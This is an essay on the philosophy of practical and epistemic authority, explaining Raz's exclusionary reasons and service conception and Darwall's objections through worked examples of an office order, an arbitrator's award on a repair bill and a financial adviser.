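# Preemptive and Persuasive Authority: When Someone's Word Should Replace Your Own Reasons

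## Obeying an order, trusting an expert and being convinced

Authority is the standing that makes a person's word count because it is theirs. Managers have it over their staff, referees over players and courts over the parties before them. Doctors have it in a different way, over patients seeking a diagnosis. Philosophers of law distinguish two ways in which a directive, ruling or interpretation can count. If it has preemptive authority, it replaces some of the reasons a person would otherwise weigh, whereas persuasive authority, in the strict sense, gives it only as much weight as the reasons offered for it. Much of the vocabulary comes from the legal philosophers H.L.A. Hart, Joseph Raz and Frederick Schauer, who wanted to understand how law binds people. The question of how far to defer arises with arbitrators, earlier judgments, diagnoses and, lately, AI systems' readings of texts.

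Schauer (1992) observed in *The Questions of Authority* that the US Supreme Court sometimes says silly things and his friends sometimes say sound ones, yet in law the Court's silly statements still count for more. Why anyone should give weight to a silly statement depends on the kind of weight, and a small office example can show the different kinds.

Ruth has written a letter to a customer, apologising for a late delivery and offering to pay for the spoiled goods. She is about to send it when her colleague Owen says, "Don't send that letter." Owen might be speaking as her manager, or he might be a lawyer in the firm who has no power over her but whose judgment she trusts. Or he might be showing her the date on the order form, because she copied hers from the wrong file and this customer's delivery came on time. In that case, his job doesn't matter. Ruth has a good reason not to send the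 letter in each version, but the reasons differ, so a change to the story could remove her reason in one version and leave it intact in another.

### Reasons, and reasons about reasons

In this literature, a reason is a fact that counts in favour of doing something. *Do We Have Reasons to Obey the Law?* (Flanigan 2020) uses the term for facts that count whether or not the person is aware of them. The customer's three-week wait is a reason for Ruth to send the letter, and the expense of compensation is a reason not to. Ordinary considerations like these are first-order reasons, and we normally weigh them against each other. If the case for sending the letter is stronger, Ruth ought to send it, though the expense is still a reason against.

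Raz noticed that some reasons do not seem to be weighed against others at all. In his example, which Adams retells in *In defense of exclusionary reasons*, a father called Colin promises his wife to decide about their son's education only on the basis of the son's interests. School fees, the neighbours' opinion and the wider social effects of private schooling would normally bear on the choice, but after the promise Colin is not to act on them. The promise is a second-order reason, which is a reason about reasons. More exactly, it is an exclusionary reason, a reason not to act on certain first-order reasons. The fees are as high as before, and nothing has outweighed them. This is why someone can decide correctly and still feel regret, as when a judge imposes the minimum sentence that a rule requires on a defendant whose circumstances call for leniency.

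Moore (2023), a critic who debated exclusionary reasons with Raz for decades, finds in *Requiem for a Concept* that Raz consistently took them to bear on what moves a person to act. Someone subject to an exclusionary reason may therefore still go through the excluded arguments for amusement or as an exercise, so long as she does not trust the result enough to act on it. Ruth, for example, can still compose the case for sending the letter.

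On Raz's analysis, a manager's order therefore gives Ruth both a first-order reason not to send the letter and an exclusionary reason not to act on some of the reasons for sending it. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Legal Obligation and Authority* (2003) stresses that an obligation excludes only some reasons, typically including at least convenience and ordinary preference, and that an exclusionary reason need not settle the matter.

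We can use invented numbers to illustrate how this differs from an order that is merely very weighty. Suppose the customer's wait counts 5 for sending the letter and the expense counts 3 against, so sending wins by 2. If Owen's order is an ordinary reason with a weight of 4, the balance becomes 7 to 5 against sending. But if the wait grows long enough to count for 8, the letter should go after all. Suppose instead that the order excludes the customer's wait. Ruth then may not act on the wait, whether it counts for 8 or 80. A reason that the order does not exclude could still justify sending the letter, such as a warning in the last paragraph that the goods may be poisonous.

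### What a manager changes and what a lawyer changes

Owen has practical authority as a manager, which is authority over what people are to do, and epistemic authority as a lawyer, which is authority over what people should believe. Many writers call the second kind theoretical authority. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy notes that experts do not typically claim obedience, and need not even claim a right to be believed.

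An order also changes a person's reasons, whereas expert advice changes what the person believes about them. Moore gives the example of a weather forecaster who predicts rain, and so a poor day for a picnic. Getting wet was already a reason against picnicking in the rain, and the forecast gives people grounds for believing that this reason applies today. Similarly, if the letter admits liability, that fact already counted against sending it, and Owen the lawyer makes Ruth aware of it. Owen the manager gives her a new reason when he tells her not to send it.

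The difference shows when Owen is wrong. If he is the lawyer and has misread the law, the letter admits nothing and the reason he reported never existed, although Ruth was sensible to trust him. If he is the manager and has misjudged the letter, his order may still bind her, even though sending the letter would have been better for everyone. An instruction that bound her only when it was right would be advice. McMyler (2014), in *Theoretical Anarchism*, treats it as part of the ordinary idea of a command that a person can be bound to do as directed even if she thinks the command mistaken.

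### Hart on content-independence

Despite these differences, the manager's order and the lawyer's advice both carry weight because of who gives them. Hart gave the standard account of this in *Commands and Authoritative Legal Reasons* (1982). He was arguing against Jeremy Bentham, who had explained laws as commands and commands as declarations of what a superior wants. Hart thought that Bentham had missed what is distinctive about a command, and that Thomas Hobbes had seen it in the seventeenth century. Hobbes wrote that a command is when a man says to do or not do something "without expecting other reason than the will of him that says it".

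Hart drew two features of commands from that remark. One is that a command is peremptory. The word comes from Roman law, where it described procedural steps that cut off further argument. The commander intends his will to replace the other person's deliberation. If he offered it as a consideration, even the strongest one, he would be presupposing that she was going to deliberate. Hart acknowledged that this idea was close to Raz's exclusionary reasons.

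A command is also content-independent. Owen may tell Ruth not to send a letter, to book a room and to redo a budget. The actions have nothing in common, yet he intends each instruction to be a reason to do as he says, "independently of the nature or character of the actions to be done". Hart contrasted this with shutting a window to keep out the cold, where the reason depends on what shutting the window achieves.

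Hart thought that expert authority works in a similar way. People who accept a great astrophysicist as an authority take her statement as a reason to believe it without weighing the arguments themselves, and they would do the same for a different statement in the same field. Hart did not think that this obliged anyone to believe. He also thought that content-independence had limits. A promise can bind someone to any of a huge range of actions, but nobody can validly promise to do something immoral.

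Adams, in *In Defense of Content-Independence*, makes the idea more precise. A child whose parent says "Go to bed" has a reason to obey, and would still have one if the parent said "Eat your peas" instead. The child would have no such reason if the order came from a passing stranger. The source therefore determines whether the reason exists and how strong it is, while the content determines only what it is a reason to do.

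P. Markwick, writing in 2000, doubted that content-independence distinguishes a special kind of reason. If the fact that an action would produce the most happiness is a reason to do it, that is equally a reason to do any other action of which it is true. By that test almost every reason is content-independent, including the ones that philosophers usually offer as examples of the opposite. Adams replies that the distinction applies only to reasons that involve a container and its content, such as a command, which involves both the act of speaking and what the speaker says to do. "It would produce the most happiness" involves nothing of the sort. Flanigan concedes that content-independence is not peculiar to law, but argues that it would still be informative to learn that "the law demands it" is a reason for an action whatever the action is. Adams's restriction seems the better reply here,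 because orders, rulings and diagnoses all have a speaker and a content, and someone can vary one while holding the other fixed.

### Replacing, adding weight and convincing

Counting because of who said it and settling the matter are different features, and a statement can have one without the other. Hart found both in commands, which makes it even easier to assume that the first implies the second.

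A request can give someone a new reason to act and still leave them free to weigh it against their other reasons. Enoch (2011), in *Giving Practical Reasons*, imagines asking someone to look at the draft of a mediocre paper on a subject that does not interest them. The request gives them a reason to read it, which they did not have before. Enoch calls this robust reason-giving. He distinguishes it from pointing out a reason that was already there and from merely triggering one, as when a rise in postage gives Ruth a new reason to use email only because she already had a reason to save money. The person asked to read the draft may still decline, perhaps because they are busy. Moore, setting out Raz's view, likewise says that requests between friends create new reasons but leave the hearer free to weigh the pros and cons.

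Suppose Owen is Ruth's friend, rather than her manager or a lawyer, and says, "Don't send that letter, as a favour to me." He could have asked the same favour about another letter, but a stranger could not have asked it. By Adams's substitutions, the reason is content-independent. But Ruth can weigh the favour against the customer's three-week wait and decide, without disrespecting Owen, that the customer matters more. Adams says that a content-independent reason need not be an overriding one. Owen's request has source-based weight, meaning that it counts alongside her other reasons because of who made it, and strong enough opposing reasons will defeat it.

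Threats work differently from orders, though managers often combine the two. Hart regarded the threat of punishment as a fallback for when the other person does not accept the command as peremptory. The threat enters her deliberation by making one option worse. On Adams's account, its force also depends on its content. A robber who threatens to kill gives his victim a strong reason to hand over a wallet, while one who threatens a weak poke in the arm gives hardly any. An employee who complies only because she fears dismissal is weighing consequences, so the order has not replaced her own reasons.

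In the last case, Owen shows Ruth the order form. Once she has checked it, her reason for not sending the letter does not depend on who showed it to her. It would be just as strong if a stranger had pointed out the date or she had found the error herself. This is persuasive authority in the strict sense, though "authority" may not be the right word for it. Lawyers use the phrase more loosely, for any source that a court may follow but need not, so their usage also covers much of the weight that courts give a source because of where it comes from. Schauer came to think that the phrase contradicts itself.

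Many real arguments mix showing and telling, because the listener can follow some steps and has to take others on trust. If Ruth accepts Owen's claim that the date is wrong without looking at the form, she is trusting him on that step, and his reliability matters again.

The difference between replacing reasons and adding weight is also not the same as the difference between practical and epistemic authority. A manager can give Ruth an order, or express a preference and leave the decision to her. Philosophers disagree about whether a lawyer's opinion should replace Ruth's own amateur reading of the law or be added to it as further evidence. Raz once held that the advice of a friend who knows the stock market well is an exclusionary reason, though according to Moore he later seems to have changed his mind.

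### Authority in fact and legitimate authority

Suppose the firm ended Owen's appointment as manager on Monday, but nobody has told the staff. On Tuesday he says, "Don't send that letter," and Ruth puts it away without question, as everyone in the office would. Owen still has authority in fact, or *de facto* authority, because people recognise him as in charge and act accordingly. He no longer has legitimate authority, the kind that makes it true that they ought to do as he says.

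Hart made a similar distinction about experts. If you call someone a scientific authority, you commit yourself to the view that they have the necessary knowledge, but if you say that people regard them as an authority, you only report what those people believe. He thought legislatures were more complicated. Raz held that judges who accept a legislature's authority must believe, or at least pretend to believe, that it is morally legitimate. Hart disagreed, arguing that a judge may apply statutes because she swore an oath on taking office or wants to continue an established practice, and may have no view about the legislature's moral standing.

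De facto authority also requires more than influence. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy gives the examples of a competitive market and nuclear deterrence during the Cold War, both of which guided behaviour without being legal systems. Effective authorities also claim to be justified or are generally recognised as justified. A person can do what someone orders without obeying. In McMyler's example, a man with no authority orders another to hand over his wallet. The second man does so, but for his own reason, having seen that the first man could really use the money.

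Philosophical anarchists hold that all authority over action is like this man's, in that no one can bind others simply by directing them. Robert Paul Wolff, the best known of them, defined obedience as doing what someone says because he says it, and thought it conflicts with a duty to remain the author of one's own decisions. A philosophical anarchist can still agree that Ruth has excellent reasons to leave the letter unsent, such as keeping her job or sparing the firm confusion, but denies that Owen's word could ever be such a reason by itself.

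How people actually treat Owen cannot settle that dispute. Ruth lets his order replace her own reasons, and this would be equally true if he were an impostor. Whether she should do so depends on what makes authority legitimate, a question Raz tried to answer with three theses that he illustrated with an arbitrator.

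## An arbitrator's award: Raz's service conception

Joseph Raz (1939–2022) published the three theses in "Authority and Justification" (1985) and again in *The Morality of Freedom* (1986), which Finnis, in *Joseph Raz* (2025), calls his most substantial monograph. Raz named the resulting account the service conception because it holds that authority is legitimate when it helps people do what they already have reason to do. In *The Problem of Authority* (2006), he described the underlying problem as how anyone could justify "subjecting one's will to that of another". He also acknowledged there that many readers had found his answer implausible and that it might look too thin.

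In Raz's example, two people refer a dispute to an arbitrator and agree to abide by the decision. Raz does not say what the dispute is about, so suppose that Frank quoted Nora £700 to repair the coffee machine in her café, then billed her £1,200. The extra £500 was £300 for a new pump (the old one turned out to be cracked), £100 for the two hours he spent fitting it, and £100 for working on a Sunday, as Nora had asked. Nora objects that she agreed to £700, that Frank never rang her before fitting the pump, and that he finished two days late, which cost her sales. They take the bill to Edith, a retired engineer, who awards Frank £950. She reaches that figure as follows.

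| Consideration | Favours | What Edith does with it |
|---|---|---|
| The quote | Nora | Starts from £700 |
| The cracked pump | Frank | Adds £300, since Nora needed a new one anyway |
| Sunday work at Nora's request | Frank | Adds £100 |
| Two hours' fitting | Frank | Adds nothing, because Frank should have rung first |
| No call before the extra work | Nora | Uses it to disallow the fitting charge |
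| Two days' delay | Nora | Takes off £150 for lost sales |

The £950 reflects all six considerations, including the two hours Frank spent on the fitting, which Edith decided should not raise the price.

Neither of them is happy with the award. Nora thinks the delay cost her £250 because it ran into a bank holiday, so she thinks she owes £850. Frank thinks £50 is plenty for the delay and that Nora should pay for the fitting, so he thinks she owes £1,150. Before the award, Nora could have justified paying £850 by pointing to her lost sales. According to Raz, she no longer can. The sales are still lost, but when she decides how much to pay, Edith's award replaces that consideration and the other five.

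The award does not replace reasons that were never part of the dispute. If the bank freezes Nora's account by mistake, she has a reason to pay late that Edith did not consider. Frank may waive £50 because his daughter works at the café, and Nora can hire somebody else next time. Raz also allows the parties to refuse an award if the arbitrator took a bribe or was drunk while considering the case, or if important new evidence unexpectedly turns up, such as a photograph showing that the old pump was sound.

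Unlike people subject to most authorities, Nora and Frank chose Edith and promised to accept her decision. That promise by itself gives them a reason to abide by it, but Raz did not want his theory to rest on promises. Kirby (2017), in *The Service Conception*, explains that Raz gives consent only a marginal role, in which it can make an authority legitimate that would otherwise fall just short. The theses therefore have to hold for people who never consented, including most people subject to a legal system.

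### The three theses

Raz's dependence thesis holds that an authority should base its directives on reasons that "already independently apply to the subjects" and that bear on what they should do. He called these dependent reasons. Edith meets this requirement by basing her award on the quote, the pump and the rest. She would have breached it if she had raised the award because she hoped for a discount on her own repairs.

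Dependent reasons include more than a person's interests. Nora has a reason to pay Frank what she owes him, even though she would be richer if she didn't, so Edith can serve her by directing her to pay £100 more than she wanted to. An authority can also satisfy the thesis and still get things wrong. On Kirby's reading, a directive must come from the authority's own attempt to assess and weigh the relevant reasons, and an honest attempt can fail, for example if Edith overlooked the bank holiday.

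The normal justification thesis is about whether someone has authority. *The Authority of Law and Indirect Theories of Decision-Making* (Rocchè, 2026) quotes it from *The Morality of Freedom*: the normal way to establish authority over a person is to show that he "is likely better to comply with reasons which apply to him" if he accepts the directives as binding and tries to follow them than if he tries to follow the reasons directly. Edith knows what pumps cost and has nothing to gain from the result, while Nora knows her own takings better than Edith does but would like a smaller bill. The comparison could easily come out differently on another subject, so Edith may have authority over the bill and none over how Nora makes coffee. Raz also required that the matter not be one people had better decide for themselves, and in 2006 he required that they be able to know who has authority over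 them.

Under the preemption thesis, a legitimate authority's directive to do something is a reason to do it, but subjects should not add this reason to all their others. It "should exclude and take the place of some of them". Himma (2006), in *Just 'Cause You're Smarter than Me Doesn't Give You a Right to*, describes the thesis as the claim that directives purport to replace the subject's judgments about what she should do, which may be an easier way to picture it. Edith's award can displace Nora's calculation of how her lost sales should affect the bill, though it cannot change the fact that she lost them.

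Raz derived preemption from dependence and normal justification. If Edith has followed the dependence thesis, her figure already takes account of the six considerations. If she also passes the normal justification test, her figure is likely to be closer than Nora's to the sum those considerations support. Nora therefore has two answers based on the same considerations, and better grounds for relying on Edith's. Raz insisted that Nora should rely on Edith's figure even when it is mistaken. If people could challenge a directive every time it was wrong, he wrote, the advantage of accepting the authority as a more reliable guide "would disappear".

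Nora would do better if she ignored only the mistaken awards, but she can't tell which those are. She can only pick out the awards she *believes* are mistaken, and the normal justification thesis applies because her beliefs about this are less reliable than Edith's. (An award of £95,000, where Edith has obviously misplaced a decimal point, raises a separate problem about clear mistakes.) Rocchè describes following the awards as an indirect strategy, in which people do better at a goal by aiming at something else, as Nora gets closer to paying what she owes by trying to pay what Edith said.

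Rocchè distinguishes this argument from one about how authority feels. When somebody does the right thing by disobeying an unjust but legitimate order, people may want to both decorate and court-martial him. This suggests they take the order to work on a different level from ordinary reasons. But Rocchè points out that this could show at most that our concept of authority involves exclusion, and we might be wrong to think that anything falls under that concept. Rocchè also reports the objection that conflicts between ordinary reasons produce the same mixed feelings. The case for exclusion therefore has to depend mainly on the argument from what authorities are for.

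### Counting the same reason twice

Raz also defended preemption by arguing that it avoids double counting. The award already reflects the parties' reasons, so anyone who weighs it alongside those reasons counts the reasons twice.

The mistake is easy to make. Suppose Nora says, "I accept the £950, but he was two days late," and takes off £150 for her lost sales. Edith had already deducted £150 for the delay, so Nora pays £800, which is less than even she thought she owed. Frank makes the same mistake if he accepts the £950 and adds £300 for the pump. He would then be asking for £1,250, which is more than his original bill.

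It is less clear that Nora has to exclude anything to avoid the mistake. Edith allowed £150 for the delay and Nora thinks it was worth £250, so Nora could take only the missing £100 off the award. She would then pay £850 and would have counted the delay once. But £850 was her figure before she consulted Edith. If she corrects the award wherever she disagrees with it, she ends up with her own opinion, so the award makes no difference.

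This calculation leaves out the fact that Edith made the award after both parties had promised to accept it. Nora could give that fact some weight of its own, alongside the merits. This is what the earlier discussion called source-based weight, and it involves no double counting, because the promise was not among the six considerations that Edith weighed.

Nora could instead treat the award as evidence of what she owes. As Rocchè notes, the legal philosopher Donald Regan held that authoritative directives are not themselves reasons for action and can only indicate reasons that already exist. On that view, Nora has two estimates of what she owes, £950 from Edith and £850 from herself. If she gives Edith's estimate three times the weight of her own, she gets £925. She again counts nothing twice, because each estimate is a single assessment of the same six considerations, but her own view of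 the delay still affects what she pays.

So the double-counting argument refutes the crudest way of weighing an award, which is to add it to reasons it already includes. It does not show that weighing the award more carefully is a mistake, so Raz needs another argument for saying that Nora should leave her own figure out altogether.

One candidate is accuracy. Whether £925 is likely to be nearer the truth than £950 depends on how reliable Nora and Edith each are and on whether they tend to make the same errors, which is also the main question when a patient disagrees with a doctor. Bias is a more promising ground in Nora's case. Gur (2018), in *Legal Directives and Practical Reasons*, draws on psychological research on self-serving bias, on people's habit of overrating themselves and on their tendency to discount the future too steeply. He argues that law is useful partly because its structure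 counteracts such biases, and that it could not do this properly if people merely weighed its directives against their other reasons. The same biases would distort the weighing. Nora and Frank lived through the same two-day delay, but she values it at £250 and he values it at £50. If either of them adjusts Edith's award towards their own estimate, they bring back some of the bias that they went to her to escape.

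Gur also rejects preemption, because even competent authorities sometimes issue directives so plainly immoral that people should refuse to follow them. He recommends a law-abiding attitude somewhere between weighing and exclusion. But his argument about bias gives Raz a better reason for exclusion than the arithmetic does.

A simpler problem with averaging is that it leaves the parties in disagreement even when both do it. Suppose Frank also gives Edith's figure three times the weight of his own, and gets £1,000. Nora is offering £925. Both have been reasonable and have deferred heavily to the arbitrator, but they are still £75 apart. If they sent the £75 to another arbitrator and averaged again in the same way, they would be £18.75 apart.

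### What the parties may still think and do

A person can still go over excluded arguments in her head, as the case of Ruth's letter showed. Raz made this point about the arbitrator too, and added that the parties may criticise the decision, for instance because the arbitrator ignored a reason or misjudged its importance. Nora can keep recalculating her bank holiday takings, tell Edith that £150 was far too low, and advise her friends to find a different arbitrator. All of this is consistent with accepting Edith's authority, as long as Nora pays the £950.

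Like Owen's order to Ruth, the award gives Nora both a first-order reason and an exclusionary one. Raz sometimes called this combination a protected reason. In *On the Exclusionary Scope of Razian Reasons*, Moreso (2024) credits him with the idea that legal norms in general provide such reasons. Nora has a reason to pay £950, and it is protected because she may not pay less because of her lost sales.

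Neither half would be enough alone. If the award were only a reason to pay, Nora could weigh it against the bank holiday and send £850. If it only excluded other reasons, she would know what to disregard but not what to pay. Colin's promise about his son's education only excluded reasons. It ruled out the school fees and the neighbours' opinion as reasons but didn't pick a school.

Philosophers differ slightly over how much a protected reason excludes. Moreso describes it as excluding reasons against the required action, and Kirby quotes Raz as saying in 2006 that exclusionary reasons do not stop people relying on reasons for that action. Rocchè reads *The Morality of Freedom* as allowing that some reasons for the action might be excluded too. The difference hardly matters for most purposes. If Nora pays the £950 partly because she sees that Frank had to buy a pump, nobody has cause to complain.

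Double counting matters a little more when a reason from outside the dispute conflicts with the award. Suppose Nora's rent is due the day she must pay Frank, and she can't afford both. She may weigh the rent against the award, but if she also counts the pump and the Sunday work, she makes the case for paying Frank look stronger than it is. The double-counting argument is sound here, even though it did not show that Nora must set aside her own view of the bill.

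One worry is that Nora seems to do the right thing for the wrong reason. She ought to pay for the pump because Frank supplied it, but she pays because Edith told her to. Raz's answer depends on a distinction between conforming to a reason and complying with it. As Kirby explains the terms, a person conforms to a reason if she acts consistently with it, and complies if she also acts that way because she understands the reason and it motivates her. Nora conforms to her reason to pay for the pump, but she complies with it only if the fact that Frank supplied the pump is part of what motivates her.

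For Raz, the purpose of authority is to improve conformity with reasons. The 1986 wording of the normal justification thesis uses "comply", but Kirby restates it with "conform", and he is surely right to. A directive that excludes acting on certain reasons could hardly be meant to make people act on them. Frank has no grounds for complaint either, because he gets his money whichever reason Nora acted on when she paid.

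Authority works poorly, however, when what matters most is a person's motive for acting. If Edith had ordered Frank to apologise to Nora for the delay, he would have said the right words because the award required them, and Nora might reasonably feel that this was not what she was owed.

Kirby points out that conforming to reasons isn't enough, because people can conform out of fear or because somebody has manipulated them. Frank's large cousin could frighten Nora into paying £950 as reliably as Edith could get her to pay it. Kirby therefore suggests that, for Raz, people must use authority with the intention of conforming better. He quotes Raz's 2006 remark that a person who follows an authority remains self-reliant, since it is "one's own judgment which directs one to recognize the authority of another". Nora relies on her own judgment when she accepts Edith as an arbitrator, and then accepts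 Edith's judgment about the bill in place of her own.

### Settling a question without knowing the answer

So far Edith has known more than the parties, or at least been less biased. Raz's account does not require either. Suppose she does not know what a pump costs and has no special talent for fairness. Nora and Frank still have a reason to end their dispute, and neither of them can end it alone.

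If they went to court, each would spend perhaps £250 on fees and lost work. Nora would be £1,100 out of pocket even if the judge accepted her price of £850, and Frank would be left with £900 even if the judge accepted his price of £1,150. Any award between £900 and £1,100 is therefore better for both of them than total victory in court, so they need somebody to name a figure. Their reason to be done with the matter existed before Edith got involved, so it is a dependent reason like the others. They satisfy it better by following her award than by each insisting on their own number. Her award can therefore meet the normal justification thesis even though nobody, including Edith, knows what the repair was worth.

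Authorities provide a similar service when people need to coordinate. Jaffey (2011), in *Authority in the Common Law*, gives the standard example, in which no convention yet exists about which side of the road to drive on. Left is no better than right, so no expert could work out the answer, but an authority can stipulate that everyone should drive on the left. Jaffey notes that this works only if people already recognise it as an authority, because its choice solves the problem only if most drivers follow it. Here de facto authority is part of what makes the authority legitimate. If Owen, the manager in the earlier example whose appointment has lapsed, told the nation's motorists to keep left, he would not solve their problem, because they don't recognise him as an authority.

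But coordination gives exclusion less support than one might expect. Once everybody drives on the left, each driver has an ordinary and overwhelming reason to do the same, because otherwise she will hit someone. She doesn't have to set any of her reasons aside. Exclusion matters more when people care which solution they get. Jaffey observes that the rules of a regulatory system are often contentious, though they may seem arbitrary to the people who must follow them. Nora and Frank are in much the same position, since both want the matter settled but at different figures.

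I think the best argument for exclusion in the arbitrator's case is that an award settles the bill, whether or not anyone is prepared to go to court over it, if the parties treat it as replacing their own figures. This argument does not depend on Edith being wise. A defender of weighing could say that the cost of going to court fully explains Nora's reason to pay: she believes that £950 is £100 too much, but a court case would cost her £250. On that account, her reason to pay depends on whether Frank would actually sue. If she guesses that he won't go to court over £100, she can send him £850 without making a mistake. Frank will guess that she might do this, and he will be less willing to accept arbitration the next time.

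### Finding out what the arbitrator decided

Edith's decision can't help the parties unless they can tell what it is. In another essay of 1985, "Authority, Law, and Morality", Raz imagined parties who learn only that their arbitrator has made the correct decision. That would not help Nora, who already wanted to pay the correct amount. To find out what it was, she would have to do Edith's job herself and go back through the quote, the pump, the Sunday and the delay. Raz concluded that a decision helps people only if they can find out what it is "by means other than the considerations" that it was supposed to settle.

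In 2007 the legal philosophers Brian Leiter and Mark Greenberg questioned this requirement in a Leiter Reports blog post, *Authorities that Perform a “Partial Service”*. They imagined ten reasons that bear on a decision and an authority that correctly tells people to act on only two of them. People would still have to think about those two reasons to find out what they should do, but they would no longer be led astray by the other eight, so the authority would have helped them. Edith might likewise have told Nora and Frank to fix the price by the quote and the pump alone. They would have had to do the sum themselves, and they would probably have agreed on £1,000.

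Leiter and Greenberg were ultimately challenging Raz's use of his requirement against soft positivism, the view that a society's tests for valid law can include moral ones. If a directive can serve people while leaving them some of the moral reasoning, perhaps a legal system can too. Michael Steven Green replied in the comments that Raz had always expected directives to exclude only some reasons, and that an authority adds nothing to the reasons it doesn't exclude. That seems right about the coffee machine. The parties can understand "Use only the quote and the pump" without reopening the question of the delay, and Edith has settled something about the delay but not the price. Raz's requirement still holds for whatever the authority does settle.

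In his reply, John Gardner argued that if the lawfulness of an act depends on the actual force of certain reasons, and not on what an official decides about them, the official's ruling fails whenever she gets those reasons wrong. Suppose Edith had made her decision conditional on the merits by writing, "Nora is to pay £950, provided that this is fair," and Nora doesn't think it is. If the proviso means what it appears to mean, Nora has to decide whether the payment is fair before she knows whether she has to pay, so Edith has left them to answer the question they brought to her.

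The requirement also limits how people may interpret a directive. Suppose Nora had already given Frank a deposit of £200, and the award reads, "Nora is to pay Frank £950 for the repair." She might owe another £950 or only another £750. To find out which Edith decided, Nora can look at the wording, the bill they gave Edith and what arbitrators usually mean by such phrases, or she can ring Edith. If Nora instead asks which sum would be fairer, given how late Frank was, she is reopening the dispute rather than interpreting the award.

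Nora can still look at Edith's reasons. Edith's notes show that she started with the £700 quote for the whole job and adjusted it up and down, so the £950 is evidently a total price. The deposit counts towards it, and Nora owes £750. To work this out, Nora had to read about the pump and the delay, but only as evidence of what Edith had in mind. She can ask what Edith thought the delay was worth, but the award has replaced the question of what it was actually worth. Jaffey draws a similar conclusion about law from Raz's theory, on which the content of a legal rule expresses the intention of the authority that made it, and people can establish that content without moral judgment.

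Nora may find it hard to tell whether she is interpreting the award or acting on an excluded reason. She might notice that the award is for "the repair" and argue that a new pump is a replacement, a reading that would save her £300. If she finds that reading attractive because she thinks the pump was overpriced, she is acting on an excluded reason, even if she calls it interpretation. She can check by asking whether she would read the words the same way if doing so cost her £300.

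Raz also distinguished between what follows from an authority's decisions and what the authority has endorsed. Edith allowed £100 for Sunday work. Frank may infer that Nora owes him another £100 for every Sunday he works at her request, and if the circumstances are the same, it may be hard to accept the award and resist the inference. But Edith considered only one bill and one Sunday, so Frank cannot claim her authority for a conclusion he drew himself.

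If Edith's notes had not shown how she reached £950, and she had died the week after, there might be no fact about whether she meant to include the deposit. Jaffey recognises that a directive that is not fully specified leaves moral questions open, and Nora and Frank would then have to settle the £200 on its merits. They would not be defying Edith, because she had made no decision on that point that could replace their reasons.

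## A financial adviser's instructions: whether knowing better gives a right to direct

Nora and Frank had promised to accept Edith's award, and they needed somebody to end their dispute. Stephen Darwall, a moral philosopher at Yale, devised a case with no promise and no dispute, so only the authority's better judgment could justify obedience. McBride (2011) quotes it in *Darwall Versus Raz on Practical Authority*. Darwall has reasons of self-interest to save for his retirement, apart from any duty to support himself or anyone else. He would save more wisely if he followed a financial expert's directives, and he has no sufficient reason not to. By the normal justification thesis, the expert should have authority over him.

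Suppose Nora is in this position. She saves £200 a month, and left to herself she sells when prices fall and buys back after they have risen, earning an average of 2% a year. If she treated instructions from Helen, a financial adviser, as orders, she would earn 5% and have about £82,000 after twenty years instead of £59,000. Advice alone would not achieve this, because Nora believes Helen's advice to stay invested but sells anyway when she sees the news. Darwall needs a detail like this because he specifies that the client would do better to treat the expert as entitled to give him orders, and not only as a good source on what he should do.

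Helen tells Nora to put this month's money in the index fund, but Nora leaves it in the bank. Nora has probably been foolish, but it is harder to believe she has breached a duty to Helen. Yet Raz himself wrote that anyone who exercises authority appeals to a duty to obey. Darwall points out that the prospect of a larger pension does not imply that Nora has such a duty.

### The wrong kind of reason

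Darwall argues that the normal justification thesis offers the wrong kind of reason. *Three Conceptions of Practical Authority* (Star and Delmas, 2011) traces the idea to P.F. Strawson's essay "Freedom and Resentment". Blaming a goalkeeper for the rain might make him train harder, which would be a reason to blame him, but it would not make the rain his fault. Darwall makes a similar point about John Stuart Mill's defence of rights. Even if people would be happier in a society that protected a supposed right, that would not show that anybody has it.

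Applied to Helen, the argument goes roughly like this:

1. If Helen has practical authority over Nora, she can demand that Nora buy the fund, and Nora is answerable to her if she doesn't.
2. The normal justification thesis supports Helen's authority with the fact that Nora would be £23,000 better off if she treated Helen's instructions as binding.
3. That fact is a good reason for Nora to treat them as binding.
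4. But an instruction can be worth treating as binding without being binding.
5. So the £23,000 does not give Helen the standing to demand anything.

The first step is the contentious one. Darwall thinks that four things imply one another: authority, legitimate demands, the reasons those demands create, and accountability to the person making them. He thinks nothing outside this circle can establish any of them. If a man is standing on your foot, you can demand that he move, and he owes it to you to do so. Your standing to demand this does not come from the good results of demanding it. Darwall (2011), in *Authority, Accountability, and Preemption*, agrees with Raz that authoritative directives create preemptive reasons, but thinks they do so only because people are accountable for complying with them. Raz rejected the link with accountability. He thought he was explaining the power to impose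 new duties, which governments and parents claim to have, while Darwall was concerned with who may demand that people perform the duties they already have.

Someone who agrees with Raz on that point can therefore reject the argument's first step, so Star and Delmas think Darwall does better to rely on examples. One is an alarm clock with a recorded voice that says, "You must get out of bed now!" The sleeper may do well to treat this as an order, but Darwall denies that it gives him a preemptive reason to get up. He thinks it would make no difference if the sleeper hired a person to stand by the bed and say it.

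Star and Delmas disagree. If the sleeper hired a life coach to improve his discipline, they think the coach's order to get up at seven would bind him, and they are willing to say the same of the clock. If he stayed in bed, other people could criticise him for imprudence, even if they would not blame him morally. Star and Delmas suggest that we resist this conclusion because we usually know so little about what is good for other adults. If a teacher knew everything about what was best for her student, and he had good grounds to believe this, it would no longer seem strange to them to call her an authority over him.

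This reply lowers the standard for having authority. If someone has authority over you whenever it would be imprudent to ignore their instruction, then Helen has authority over Nora. But Darwall denied that Nora owed Helen anything, not that she was imprudent. Ignoring an instruction can be imprudent without wronging the person who gave it.

### Why Raz agreed about the expert

Raz (2010), in *On Respect, Authority & Neutrality*, accepted that Darwall's expert has no practical authority, but denied that she satisfies the normal justification thesis. He said she has epistemic authority instead. The client should believe that if he is going to invest in a pension fund, it should be the one she named, because that is her expert opinion. But once the client believes this, Raz wrote, "She does not know what he should do better than he does." The client can act on his own belief, and he gains nothing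 further by obeying her.

McBride finds two principles in this reply. The first is that the normal justification thesis is not met on a matter if both parties know the same about it once the authority has given its instruction. The second is that a subject must be able to know that the authority knows better. Nora can learn from Helen's instruction which fund to buy only if she can tell that Helen is reliable. If she can, the instruction removes the difference in knowledge between them. The same happens with each later instruction, so Helen never acquires authority over Nora's investments in general.

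McBride also notices that Raz makes the expert's instruction conditional. Helen may know which fund Nora should choose if Nora is going to invest. But to tell Nora to invest at all, Helen would need to know much more, including what else Nora could do with the money and how much Nora would mind being poor at seventy.

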